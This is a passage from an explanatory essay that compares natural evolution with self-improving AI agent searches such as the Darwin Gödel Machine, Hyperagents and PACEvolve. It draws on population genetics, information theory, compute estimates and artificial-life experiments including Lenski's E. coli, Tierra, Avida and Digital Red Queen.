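A cell is a much less informative trial than a candidate agent, though. At the mutation rate Whitman and colleagues use, a bacterium with 4,000 genes passes on a new mutation in any of its genes about once in 600 divisions. Most of those mutants played no part in the evolution of wings or brains. The ancestors of humans had an effective population (roughly, the number that contribute to later generations) of around ten thousand. The figure of 10⁴⁰ covers life as a whole, and any single adaptation took far fewer trials.

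Iterations aren't equivalent to generations, because a branching search spreads them over many lineages. In one 200-iteration run described in *Hyperagents*, the lineage leading to the best mathematics grader appears to contain only five edits to how it grades, although those edits drew on lessons that other agents had recorded.

### What large numbers buy

A large population makes rare events common. Whitman and colleagues assume that a given gene mutates 4 × 10⁻⁷ times per cell division, so the probability of four simultaneous mutations in the same gene is (4 × 10⁻⁷)⁴, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²⁶. But the bacteria that feed on organic matter in the top 200 metres of the ocean produce 8.2 × 10²⁹ new cells a year. Four simultaneous mutations therefore occur in any gene they all share about 21,000 times a year, or once every 25 minutes. In 80 blind trials at the same mutation rate, the chance of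 even one mutation in a chosen gene would be about 1 in 31,000.

Large populations also carry out trials in parallel. If a lineage has a 1% chance of finding some improvement in a year, finding it will take a century on average. With 500 such lineages, there is a 99% chance that at least one finds it within the year. Parallel trials help less when each improvement depends on the one before, because the second step can't start until some lineage has taken the first. The Darwin Gödel Machine worked on two agents at a time in its main run, which shortened the wait but didn't add trials.

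The third advantage is weaker genetic drift. Drift is random change in how common a variant is, which happens because some individuals leave more offspring by luck. The biologist Motoo Kimura worked out the chance that a single new variant eventually takes over a population. For organisms with one copy of each gene, in a population of constant size $N$, it is approximately

$$u = \frac{1-e^{-2s}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

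where $s$ is the variant's advantage in fitness. Suppose the advantage is 0.1%. In a population of 100, the variant has a 1.1% chance of taking over, and a variant with no advantage has a 1% chance, so selection makes almost no difference. In a population of a million, the chances are 0.2% and 0.0001%, so the better variant is 2,000 times as likely to succeed.

This is the basis of the drift-barrier hypothesis, which Way Sung, Michael Lynch and colleagues applied to mutation rates in *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012). Selection improves a trait, such as the accuracy of DNA copying, until the next improvement would be too slight to overcome drift. Larger populations should therefore reach higher accuracy. *E. coli*, with an effective population in the millions or more, makes about 2 errors per 10 billion DNA letters per generation. Humans, with their much smaller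 effective population, make about 1 per 100 million. (Some of the difference arises because a human generation involves many cell divisions.)

Noise in test scores has a similar effect in an engineered search. Suppose an edit raises an agent's true success rate from 50% to 51%. To make that difference twice its standard error, developers would need about 20,000 independent tests of each agent, which would cost about $117,000 per agent at the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost per test. Giving both agents the same tasks would reduce the number of tests somewhat. With only 60 tasks, the improvement is practically undetectable. Making more agents doesn't help much, because each new agent needs its own tests, whereas every organism that carries a helpful variant is another test of that variant.

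Stronger drift can sometimes help invention. Lynch and John Conery argued in *The Origins of Genome Complexity* (2003) that many features of complex genomes first spread in small populations, where selection was too weak to remove them, and that some later became useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is designed to give mediocre agents a similar chance.

### How much information selection supplies

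Another way to compare the two processes is to ask how much selection can contribute to the final design. Information theory measures a choice in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking one of 80 equally likely candidates supplies at most

$$\log_2 80 \approx 6.3 \text{ bits}$$

which is slightly less than it takes to specify one character on a keyboard.

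The Darwin Gödel Machine also picks a parent in every iteration. If its archive grew steadily from 1 agent to about 42, the 80 choices could supply at most about 320 bits of information, enough for 40 characters of text. They supplied less than that because the program chose partly at random and the scores were noisy. The edit that created the `str_replace` command was much longer than 40 characters, so nearly all the information in the evolved code must have come through the language model, from its training, the developers' prompts and the logs of failed tasks.

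Biologists have made similar calculations for genomes. In *Natural Selection as the Process of Accumulating Genetic Information in Adaptive Evolution* (1961), Kimura calculated that selection supplies $\log_2(1/p)$ bits when it raises a variant from frequency $p$ to 100%. A variant that began in one individual in 1,024 therefore supplies 10 bits. J.B.S. Haldane had already shown that the number of deaths needed to replace one variant with another also depends on the logarithm of the starting frequency, so Kimura could convert a rate of selective deaths into a rate of information gain. He estimated that the ancestors of higher animals had gained about 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian period began, which is a fraction of a bit per generation if there is one generation a year.

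Robert Worden's *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995) limits the growth of genetic information expressed in an organism's visible traits to typically a few bits per generation, and to a small fraction of a bit for any one part of the organism. Worden concluded that the genetic design of the human brain can differ from that of the chimpanzee brain by at most about 5 kilobytes. If so, the difference between the two is either a small amount of information or mostly a new use of abilities their common ancestor already had.

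David MacKay showed that such limits depend heavily on sex. In a model from his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), a genome has $G$ sites, each either good or bad, and only the better half of each generation survives. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex, but can gain of the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits with it.

Suppose a genome has 10,000 sites and half of them are good. If parents' genes mix freely, the number of good sites in their offspring has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{10{,}000}/2 = 50$, and the better half of the offspring average about 40 more good sites than the whole group. Mixing then restores the variation for the next round. Without mixing, good sites in separate lineages can't combine, so one lineage has to replace all the others.

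*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022), by Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik, puts these results in a common framework. It proves that a population can't gain information faster than its size multiplied by a measure of how unequally individuals reproduce. For example, when the Illinois maize breeders kept 12 ears out of 60, they made a one-in-five choice, or 2.3 bits for each ear kept, but it takes about 40 bits to specify which 12 they were. Keeping one in five of a larger number of ears would raise only the total. How much of that information ends up in a single plant depends on how the selected plants' genes combine.

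By these measures, selection in the Darwin Gödel Machine supplies up to four bits per iteration, more than Kimura's estimate for a generation of animals. But 80 iterations supply at most a few hundred bits, while the animals in Kimura's estimate had 500 million generations. The value of a bit also depends on the options it selects between. One bit can choose between two working editing tools or between two random strings, and only the first choice is likely to be worth much.

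### How much computation would repeat evolution?

Some researchers have estimated what it would cost to repeat evolution inside a computer until it produced human-level intelligence. In their 2012 paper, Shulman and Bostrom assumed that about 10²⁵ neurons are alive at any time, most of them in insects and other small animals, and considered a billion years of evolution. A very simple simulated neuron needs about 1,000 operations per second. A billion years is about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is

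$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 3 \times 10^{16} = 3 \times 10^{44} \text{ operations}$$

More realistic neurons would multiply this by a thousand or more. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that copying the process by brute force would remain out of reach even after another century of rapid improvement in computers, although engineers might find ways to get the same result with much less computation.

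Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) used a lower figure. The report estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI by comparing it with several biological processes. For evolution, Cotra assumed that all nervous systems together performed about 10²⁵ operations per second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 10⁴¹ in total. She gave this "evolution anchor" a weight of only 10% in her forecast.

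The estimate could be far too low for a faithful copy of evolution. It covers only nervous systems and leaves out the bodies and surroundings that determined which animals survived, which could take much more computation to simulate. It also omits the roughly three billion years of evolution before animals had neurons. If observer selection means that Earth's history was unusually lucky, a typical attempt would need still more computation.

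The estimate could also be far too high for engineers, who don't have to copy the process. Evolution wasn't directed at producing intelligence, and most of the operations in the estimate took place in animals whose descendants never became especially clever. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued more broadly in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that how much computation one process used is poor evidence of how much a completely different process needs.

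Training a leading language model in 2026 takes roughly 10²⁶ operations or fewer, at least 15 orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure. Such models are better than most people at many kinds of mathematics and programming. Their performance is strong evidence against treating the evolution anchor as a minimum for those abilities. But the models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced, so their performance doesn't show that a search starting from nothing could produce those abilities with so little computation.

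Evolutionary searches use much less computation still. *Hyperagents* reports that a 100-iteration run on paper review and robot rewards uses about 84 million tokens. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, the run takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, but even if the model were a hundred times larger, almost all the computation would be in the training before the search.

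### Limits without a deadline

Evolution has a limited budget, although people sometimes treat it as unbounded and contrast it with the small budget of an engineered run. Organisms take up about 200 billion tons of carbon a year, according to Crockford, which limits how many new cells can form. Whitman and colleagues used the carbon supply to calculate that bacteria near the ocean's surface can't divide more than once every 6 to 25 days on average, although many bacteria divide within an hour in rich broth. Habitat is also limited, since the average temperature four kilometres underground reaches about 125°C, close to the maximum for life.

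These limits slow evolution but don't obviously cap what it can invent. A gene of 1,000 DNA letters has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰², so 10⁴⁰ cells can have contained only a tiny fraction of them. Most sequences are useless, though, and nobody knows how many interesting ones remain.

Evolution on Earth will also end as the Sun brightens, perhaps because carbon dioxide will fall too low for photosynthesis, according to ZME Science. But nobody chose the date, and organisms aren't adapting to it. Natural selection can prepare organisms only for an end that has happened many times before. For example, many annual plants stop growing leaves and put their resources into seeds before winter, because plants that did this in earlier years left more descendants.

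In *Hyperagents*, by contrast, the program gives each meta agent the number of iterations left. One meta agent wrote code that uses this number to decide what to try, though nobody had asked for such a rule. With more than five iterations left, the code recommends fundamental changes, such as a new design for the agent. With three to five left, it recommends refining what exists and fixing known bugs. With two or fewer, it recommends critical fixes and cautious improvements.

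An example shows why such a rule makes sense. Suppose an ordinary edit adds 1 point to an agent's score, and the agent could instead use one iteration to build a tool that makes every later edit add 1.2 points. With 10 iterations left, building the tool brings 9 × 1.2 = 10.8 points instead of 10. With 4 left, it brings only 3.6 instead of 4. The tool is worthwhile only if more than six iterations remain.

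*Hyperagents* reports bolder changes early and smaller ones later, and treats this as planning. In a 100-iteration run, the rule's advice stays the same until the last five iterations, so it can explain only a little of this pattern. Large improvements may simply be easier to find at the start.

A run with a known end is less informative about what an endless process would do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine concentrates on its most promising lineages as its budget runs down. This is sensible if only the final agent matters, but it raises the final score partly by giving up exploration that would have helped later. Extrapolating from the last part of the curve can therefore mislead, because the search was already finishing.

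### What longer runs show

The most direct evidence about budgets comes from running a search for longer. In the *Hyperagents* experiment on grading olympiad mathematics, the best graders had a median score of 0.630 after 50 iterations with a fixed meta agent. In a separate experiment, the median was 0.640 after 200 iterations with a meta agent that could keep changing. The two changes together made almost no difference, although the margins of error are wide enough that a moderate gain is still possible.

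Yan and colleagues studied longer runs. In one experiment, a language model had to recover the equation for an oscillating object from artificial data. They gave each search method 1,000 iterations and repeated every search ten times. They observed that runs that didn't find a good solution early tended to stay stuck. The chart illustrating this shows only three runs, chosen as typical, so it doesn't show how often stuck runs recover.

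The final results show how much runs of 1,000 iterations can differ. With OpenEvolve, the worst run's error was about 1,200 times the best run's. With the two-population version of PACEvolve, the system Yan and colleagues built to prevent stalling, the ratio was about 3,200. Seeing only a good run or only a bad one would therefore give the wrong idea of what 1,000 iterations can do.

Yan and colleagues think the searches stall because of what the model reads. Most attempts fail, so the history in its prompt fills up with failures, and the model goes on proposing variations of ideas it has already seen. PACEvolve keeps a shorter, organized list of ideas and also measures progress relative to the distance still to go:

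$$R_t = \frac{s_{t-1}-s_t}{s_{t-1}-r}, \qquad m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)R_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the lowest error found by step $t$, $r$ is the target, and $\beta$ determines how slowly earlier progress fades from the running average $m_t$. With a target of 0, reducing the error from 10 to 8 counts the same as reducing it from 1 to 0.8, since each closes a fifth of the gap. When $m_t$ falls below a threshold, the program can return to an earlier state, usually one from near the start, and drop the later history from the prompt.

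When these parts were added one at a time, the organized list improved the average and the best runs, but the worst runs still made little progress. Backtracking rescued the worst runs but made the best slightly worse, because it took iterations away from refining good solutions. Letting two populations share their discoveries then improved the average again. Long runs can therefore use extra iterations better if developers change how the search works. But the formula needs a target $r$, which is easy to supply when a perfect solution has zero error and doesn't exist for an endless search for new things.

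PACEvolve also tried to reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard. Successive human improvements had already cut it from about 2,700 seconds to 142.8. PACEvolve made four further kinds of improvement, which cut it to 140.2 seconds, or by 1.8%. The gains are real, but the percentage doesn't show whether the search is getting worse at finding improvements or few are left to find.

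A short rising curve is even harder to interpret. The table compares two invented searches that both start at 20%. One approaches a ceiling of 52%, and the other keeps improving at a slowing rate.

| Iteration | Search with a ceiling of 52% | Search that keeps improving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.1% | 29.5% |
| 20 | 35.6% | 35.0% |
| 40 | 43.6% | 42.0% |
| 80 | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| 320 | 52.0% | 67.7% |
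| 1,000 | 52.0% | 83.0% |

Up to iteration 80, the two never differ by more than about 2 points, which is less than the standard error of a score on 200 tasks, so a rise from 20% to 50% fits both equally well. That rise supports the claim that the search found improvements within 80 iterations, but not a prediction of what it would find in the next thousand.

### The time argument in both directions

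Evolution used huge populations and billions of years, but this doesn't show that every way of reaching the same result needs them. The time argument depends on that assumption, so it fails to establish a general limit on engineered search. The numbers of cells and candidate agents are also hard to compare, because most cells are exact copies of their parents, while almost every candidate agent contains a deliberate change.

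The number of trials still matters when neither the model's knowledge nor the feedback from tests points towards a solution, because the search then has to rely on luck and selection. Eighty trials supply very little of either, and even a million would be few by biological standards. Ocean bacteria could routinely evolve an invention that depends on several unlikely changes, none of them useful alone, while the Darwin Gödel Machine could have almost no chance of finding one.

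It is no safer to argue the reverse, as enthusiasts sometimes do, that software will soon overtake evolution because its generations are short. The Darwin Gödel Machine already produces an agent every four hours, while bacteria near the ocean's surface take about 16 days to divide. Speed allows more trials, but the longer runs show that a search can use hundreds more without getting much further. Falling prices will help only if the number of trials is what limits the search.

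Developers could test this by running the same search with the same model and tasks on a hundred times the budget, and checking whether it finds kinds of improvement that the short runs never found. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, that would mean 8,000 agents and about $2.2 million at 2025 prices.

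## Evolution in laboratories and artificial worlds

A hundredfold larger run would show what more trials do for one system, but the benchmark, selection rule and language model would stay the same. Other experiments change some of these. Biologists have let bacteria evolve in flasks for decades without choosing which ones reproduce, and computer scientists have built artificial worlds in which programs reproduce without being scored. Each experiment combines some features of nature with some of engineered search, so they give some idea of what happens without a benchmark or a selector.

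### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to fresh growth medium, and every 500 generations they store a sample, as *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold to regain their numbers, which takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 generations a day. They had gone through 73,500 generations when the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the experiment, according to *The stagnation paradox*.

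The 1% of bacteria transferred each day is roughly a random sample, so strains that multiplied more during the day make up more of it. This is natural selection in an environment that people set, whereas in the Illinois maize experiment breeders chose which ears to plant.

To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with the ancestor in equal proportions and compare how much each has grown by the end of a growth cycle. The result doesn't affect which bacteria continue in the experiment, and it shows only how the two grow in competition. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone.

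Conditions in the flasks stay much the same, so one might expect the bacteria to run out of ways to improve. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* recounts how Wiser and colleagues tested this with data from 50,000 generations. They compared two kinds of curve, which can be written as

$$w(t) = 1 + \frac{at}{t+b} \qquad \text{and} \qquad w(t) = (1+bt)^a$$

where $w$ is fitness relative to the ancestor, $t$ is the number of generations, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each curve. The hyperbola on the left levels off at $1+a$. The power law on the right has no ceiling, although its gains keep getting slower. The power law fitted the data much better, and *What is adaptation by natural selection?* adds that it predicted later fitness accurately from the early generations alone.

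Growth without a ceiling can still be very slow. If $a$ were 0.1, a tenfold increase in time would eventually raise fitness by only about 26%. After a 26% gain between generations 5,000 and 50,000, the next 26% would take until generation 500,000. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* gives two reasons for the slowdown. Lineages with different helpful mutations compete with each other, and a given mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fitter.

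A fixed environment therefore didn't stop these bacteria from improving. But most of the improvement was at living on the same food in the same flask, which isn't what people usually mean by endless innovation. The experiment's most famous innovation was the ability to eat citrate, which is in the growth medium but which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. Bacteria in one population evolved this ability after 15 years, and their descendants came to dominate that population and then diversified. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) notes that after 30 years this was still the only one of the 12 populations in which it had happened. Researchers would most likely have missed the innovation if they had kept a single flask, and would have made it look routine if they had reported only the successful one.

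Citrate use may have needed an extremely rare mutation that could have come at any time, or earlier mutations may have first made it easier to evolve. Lenski's group could test these explanations because they had frozen samples of the bacteria, which revive when thawed. They restarted the population from different points in its history and found that bacteria from later samples were more likely to evolve citrate use again, which supports the second explanation. Biologists call such dependence on earlier changes historical contingency, and *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* cites the Lenski experiment as a well-characterized case.

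The freezer resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, but researchers used the freezer to study the past, not to choose parents for the main experiment.

### Tierra and its parasites

The bacteria began with genes shaped by billions of years of evolution. The biologist Thomas Ray wanted to see what evolution would do from a much simpler starting point. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he objected that in most computer simulations of evolution, the simulator copies the candidates and selects them by criteria its designer wrote. He thought such artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", because organisms aren't free to find their own ways to succeed. In Tierra, the artificial world he built, programs have to copy themselves.

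The programs, which Ray called creatures, share a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. He wrote the first creature by hand in 80 instructions. It finds its own beginning and end, claims a block of memory of the same length, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and releases the copy as a new creature. Creatures take turns using the processor. The system does not score them, but when the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting creatures, mainly old ones and those that have caused many errors. Mutations are random changes to bits in memory.

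Parasites typically appeared within the first few million executed instructions. Creatures mark the important places in their code with short patterns, and changing one bit can turn the pattern for "copying routine starts here" into the one for "creature ends here". The mutant then measures its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copies only those 45. Its offspring has no copying routine. Creatures in Tierra can run one another's code but can't overwrite it, so the offspring finds and uses a neighbour's copying routine.

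Some creatures with 79 instructions then evolved resistance to the parasites, and a parasite with 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Hyper-parasites took over the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves from then on. After they drove the parasites extinct, creatures evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Cheaters with 27 instructions then evolved that could sit between two of these cooperators and seize control of execution as it passed from one to the other.

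Parasites also helped preserve variety. Ray ran a community with 20 sizes of host and no mutation. After 30 million instructions, only eight sizes were left. When he added one type of parasite to the same starting community, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite.

These results are good evidence that a world without a score can produce strategies nobody planned. But the pace didn't last. In runs that favoured neither large nor small creatures, creatures of about 80 instructions dominated until between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions had been executed. Creatures of about 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within one or two million more. After that, long quiet periods alternated with short chaotic ones, and in the longest run, of 2.86 billion instructions, Ray hadn't seen another such jump in size. In *Network Tierra* (1997), he wrote that the original experiment had produced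 "only modest increases in complexity". In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (2002), Standish measured the creatures' complexity in another size-neutral run and found no increase.

Ray's explanation in *Auto-catalytic evolution* was that the original Tierra posed only one basic problem, copying a string of instructions. He hoped that a version running on a network of computers would pose harder ones. He also argued in *Provoking a Spontaneous Complexity Increase* that large increases in complexity require an evolving community of organisms that affect one another. Such a community can't be sufficient, though, because the original Tierra already had hosts, parasites and cheaters.

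Even without a score, Ray still influenced which creatures did well, because each creature's share of processor time depended on its length raised to a power that he set. A power of 1 was neutral, a lower one favoured small creatures and a higher one favoured large ones. In one run that favoured large creatures, they grew to more than 23,000 instructions. As with the viruses in PACE, people set the conditions for competition without picking the winners.

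### Rewarding simpler steps in Avida

Avida is also a world of self-copying programs, but its designers can reward the programs for doing things other than copying themselves. In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* to study how evolution can produce something that needs many parts working together.

Each population had room for 3,600 organisms and began with copies of a hand-written program that could reproduce but do nothing else. An organism that correctly performed a logic function on its input numbers ran faster and so reproduced sooner. The hardest function was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The organisms had only one built-in logic instruction and had to use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest program the researchers could write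 for EQU had 19 instructions.

Rewards rose with difficulty. The two easiest functions each doubled an organism's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers then changed which of the eight simpler functions earned anything:

| What the world rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two simpler functions | 124 of 360 (34%) |
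| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations that failed produced more distinct genotypes, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million when everything earned a reward. But they lacked intermediate steps that selection could preserve. Clune's imagined IQ test for bacteria, on which they all score zero, shows the same problem on a larger scale.

No particular step was essential, since EQU evolved at least once in each of the 36 environments where one or two functions went unrewarded. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance. The successful populations also took very different routes to EQU, with between 51 and 721 steps at which offspring differed genetically from their parents.

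Lenski and colleagues traced one of these routes in detail. Of the 111 steps leading to EQU, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The mutation just before EQU appeared cut fitness by more than half, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, the function disappeared. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded this lineage, much as it would have discarded two ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent.

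Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding simpler functions. They replied that evolutionary theory requires this, since complex features evolve from simpler ones that were already useful. That is a good answer to doubts about whether evolution can produce complex features, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a system to innovate by itself, because people chose which functions to reward, from simple to complex.

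Designing the world can still be easier than specifying a solution or the route to it. The researchers didn't need to know which sequence of mutations would lead to EQU, or even which simpler functions it would build on. They only had to reward enough of those simpler functions. An engineer could similarly give a coding agent many small jobs that are useful in themselves, so that partial abilities are rewarded before the agent can do the whole task.

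But the list of rewards ended with EQU. An organism that performed all nine functions multiplied its speed by 2²⁵, or about 34 million, and a tenth function would have earned nothing more. *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra* also criticizes Avida because its organisms don't interact directly, so evolution stagnates unless they are given tasks from outside. Tierra's creatures can gain from one another, but in practice this didn't keep complexity rising either.

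### Measuring whether evolution keeps going

Comparing such worlds with life on Earth requires a measure that works for both. *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life* (Bedau and Packard, 1992) proposed one based on how long new things last. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) applied a version of it to fossils and to an artificial world called Echo.

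The first step is to decide what to track, such as genotypes in a computer or families of species in the fossil record. Each of these components has a counter, $a_i(t)$, that goes up by one for every time step in which it exists. If $D(t)$ is the number of components present, the average activity is

$$\bar{A}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)}\sum_i a_i(t)$$

If three genotypes have lasted 50, 30 and 10 steps, diversity is 3 and average activity is 30. A third statistic, new activity, tracks components that have just reached an age that suggests they are well adapted.

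Some components last a long time by luck, so Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" alongside Echo. The shadow has births and deaths at the same times as the real run, but a random draw decides which individual reproduces or dies. They set the threshold for new activity near the age at which a component is equally likely to come from the real run or the shadow. They then classified systems as having no adaptive activity, a steady supply of adaptations with limited diversity, or a steady supply with diversity that grows without limit.

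The fossil record belonged to the unlimited group in both datasets, one with 7,111 families of all kinds and one with 3,358 families of marine animals. Echo's agents can fight, trade and exchange genetic material, but its diversity stayed limited in every run. With some settings, Echo showed no more adaptive activity than its shadow. Bedau and colleagues suspected that no artificial system then in existence belonged to the unlimited group.

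This result needs caution because researchers have more fossils from recent periods than from older ones, which can make diversity seem to rise, as Bedau and colleagues acknowledged. The fossil data also had no neutral shadow, so they assumed instead that a family that lasted long enough to leave fossils was probably well adapted.

Their definition of "unbounded" is also stricter than it sounds. A quantity $f$ is unbounded only if

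$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{\sup f(t)}{t} > 0$$

where $\sup f(t)$ is the highest value so far. Diversity that grew forever as the square root of time would count as bounded, because dividing it by time gives a number that shrinks towards zero. So would the power law that describes the fitness of Lenski's bacteria. And no finite record can establish what happens in the limit.

Later researchers found that a system could pass the test without being very inventive. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models that showed unbounded activity, and concluded from their "underwhelming success" that open-endedness must involve something more. An artificial world called Geb later passed too, and its designer responded by looking for weaknesses in the test. One weakness, according to *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), is that the statistics don't distinguish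 novelty that builds on earlier novelty from novelty that doesn't.

*The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* reports another run without open-ended growth, but argues that individual organisms may be the wrong thing to measure. On Earth, individual organisms stayed about equally complex for the first two billion years of life, and the clearest growth in complexity since the Cambrian has been in ecosystems. Nobody has a good measure of an ecosystem's complexity, however. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and Ofria, 2024) adds that it is still unclear how closely novelty, complexity and adaptation are related.

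### Replicators from random code

Ray and the Avida researchers had to write the first organism themselves. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with only random code and used no fitness function. Its "soup" held 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a language with ten instructions. In each round, or epoch, the system joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran the result and separated the halves. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner.

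Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that self-replicating programs took over a soup of interacting programs within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs. This happened about as often without random mutation. In 1,000 short runs of 128 epochs, it happened only 3 times. The researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other, rather than by chance.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, revised this using a test that detects a replicator directly, without waiting for it to take over. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million tested programs on average, compared with 29 million for completely random programs. But random programs took only 450,000 when about half their bytes were working instructions, and 94,000 when the number 64 was also common. Each program is 64 bytes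 long, so that number helps a program copy itself to the right place in its partner.

Replicators could therefore be found without interaction, and sampling from a well-chosen distribution of random bytes found them much faster. But a replicator does need interaction to spread, because it can spread only by overwriting other programs. Its spread also depends on chance. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one hand-written replicator into a random soup, replicators took over within 128 epochs in only 22% of runs.

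The programming language made an even bigger difference. In SUBLEQ, no replicators arose after billions of executions, although hand-written ones spread easily. The shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance. In a variant of SUBLEQ, a 25-byte replicator was possible, but none arose there either. Having no fitness function evidently isn't enough to start evolution, let alone sustain it.

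Results varied after replicators took over. In one version, different replicators were still competing after a long time. In another, they kept changing but tended to remain broadly similar. These experiments are much better evidence about how evolution can begin than about whether it keeps producing new kinds of things.

### Changing opponents in Digital Red Queen

Another way to do without a fixed benchmark is to test programs against each other. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) does this with Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Ray had written that Core War programs probably could not evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. The paper largely avoids this problem by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write the changes.

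In each round, the search evolves a new warrior to do well in battles against all the previous champions, and the best one joins them. In a battle between $N$ warriors, those still running at each moment share the points equally, and the points add up to $N$ over the whole battle. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the other gets 0.5. A warrior's score therefore depends on its opponents, which change every round.

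Kumar and colleagues first tried the search with fixed opponents, evolving warriors separately against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average, so most had specialized in beating one opponent.

Changing opponents helped, and across 96 independent runs, later champions did better on average against 317 human-written warriors used only for testing. Champions from different runs also behaved more and more alike, although their code stayed just as different. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits, such as the eyes of insects and mammals.

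Behaviour also changed more slowly as each run went on. This is partly due to the rule, since the newest champion is one of two opponents at first but one of twenty later. The rule doesn't explain why separate runs became more alike. That convergence was weak, though, and if it kept slowing in the same way, the runs would need an exponentially large number of rounds to converge completely.

Keeping ten champions as opponents, instead of only the latest one, reduced the number of cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by 77%. Old champions thus help keep the search from going in circles, much like the anchor in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. Convergence on a good general strategy is a success for anyone who wants a robust warrior, but disappointing as a source of lasting novelty.

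### Without a benchmark or a selector

| | Lenski's *E. coli* | Tierra | Avida | Random-code soup | Digital Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which lineages continue | Nobody; people set the conditions | Nobody; Ray set the rules for processor time and deletion | Nobody; researchers set the rewards | Nobody; researchers chose the language | A program keeps the best warriors |
| What counts as success | Leaving descendants | Leaving descendants | Leaving descendants, with nine functions that speed this up | Leaving copies, once replicators exist | Outlasting earlier champions |
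| Where new variants come from | Random mutation | Random mutation and faulty execution | Random copying errors | Programs that rewrite each other, usually with random mutation | Language model edits |
| Runs reported | All 12 populations | Several long runs | 460 populations across all environments | 1,000 in the main experiment | 96 with changing opponents |
| Length | 73,500 generations | Up to 2.86 billion instructions | About 16,000 generations | 16,000 epochs | 1,000 iterations per fixed-opponent run |
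| What happened | Fitness kept rising; one population came to use citrate | Parasites and defences, then little growth in complexity | A complex function, but only with simpler steps rewarded | Replicators took over in 40% of runs | More general warriors with increasingly similar behaviour |

Lenski's flasks and Tierra had no benchmark and nobody choosing the winners, yet major innovations were still rare or soon slowed down. Removing the benchmark and the selector is therefore not enough to produce lasting novelty. Digital Red Queen replaced the fixed benchmark but kept a program that selects the winners, and its warriors grew more alike. Avida kept a list of rewards and reliably produced complicated results, but nothing beyond the last reward on the list.

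These cases can't show whether removing the benchmark is necessary, because none of them clearly achieved lasting novelty. They are also tiny compared with the biosphere, so a much larger Tierra might have kept producing novelty. But Avida's failed populations had more trials than the successful ones, which suggests that size doesn't make up for a lack of useful intermediate steps.

Organisms and programs evolved new ways to succeed where there was an unused opportunity, such as citrate in the flask or a neighbour's copying routine in memory. In nature, organisms keep creating such opportunities for each other. Ray's example is the Amazon rainforest that grows on clean white sand, where organisms adapt mostly to other living things. A developer who removed a self-improving agent's benchmark would still have to give the agent a world where what one agent makes creates new opportunities for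 later agents.
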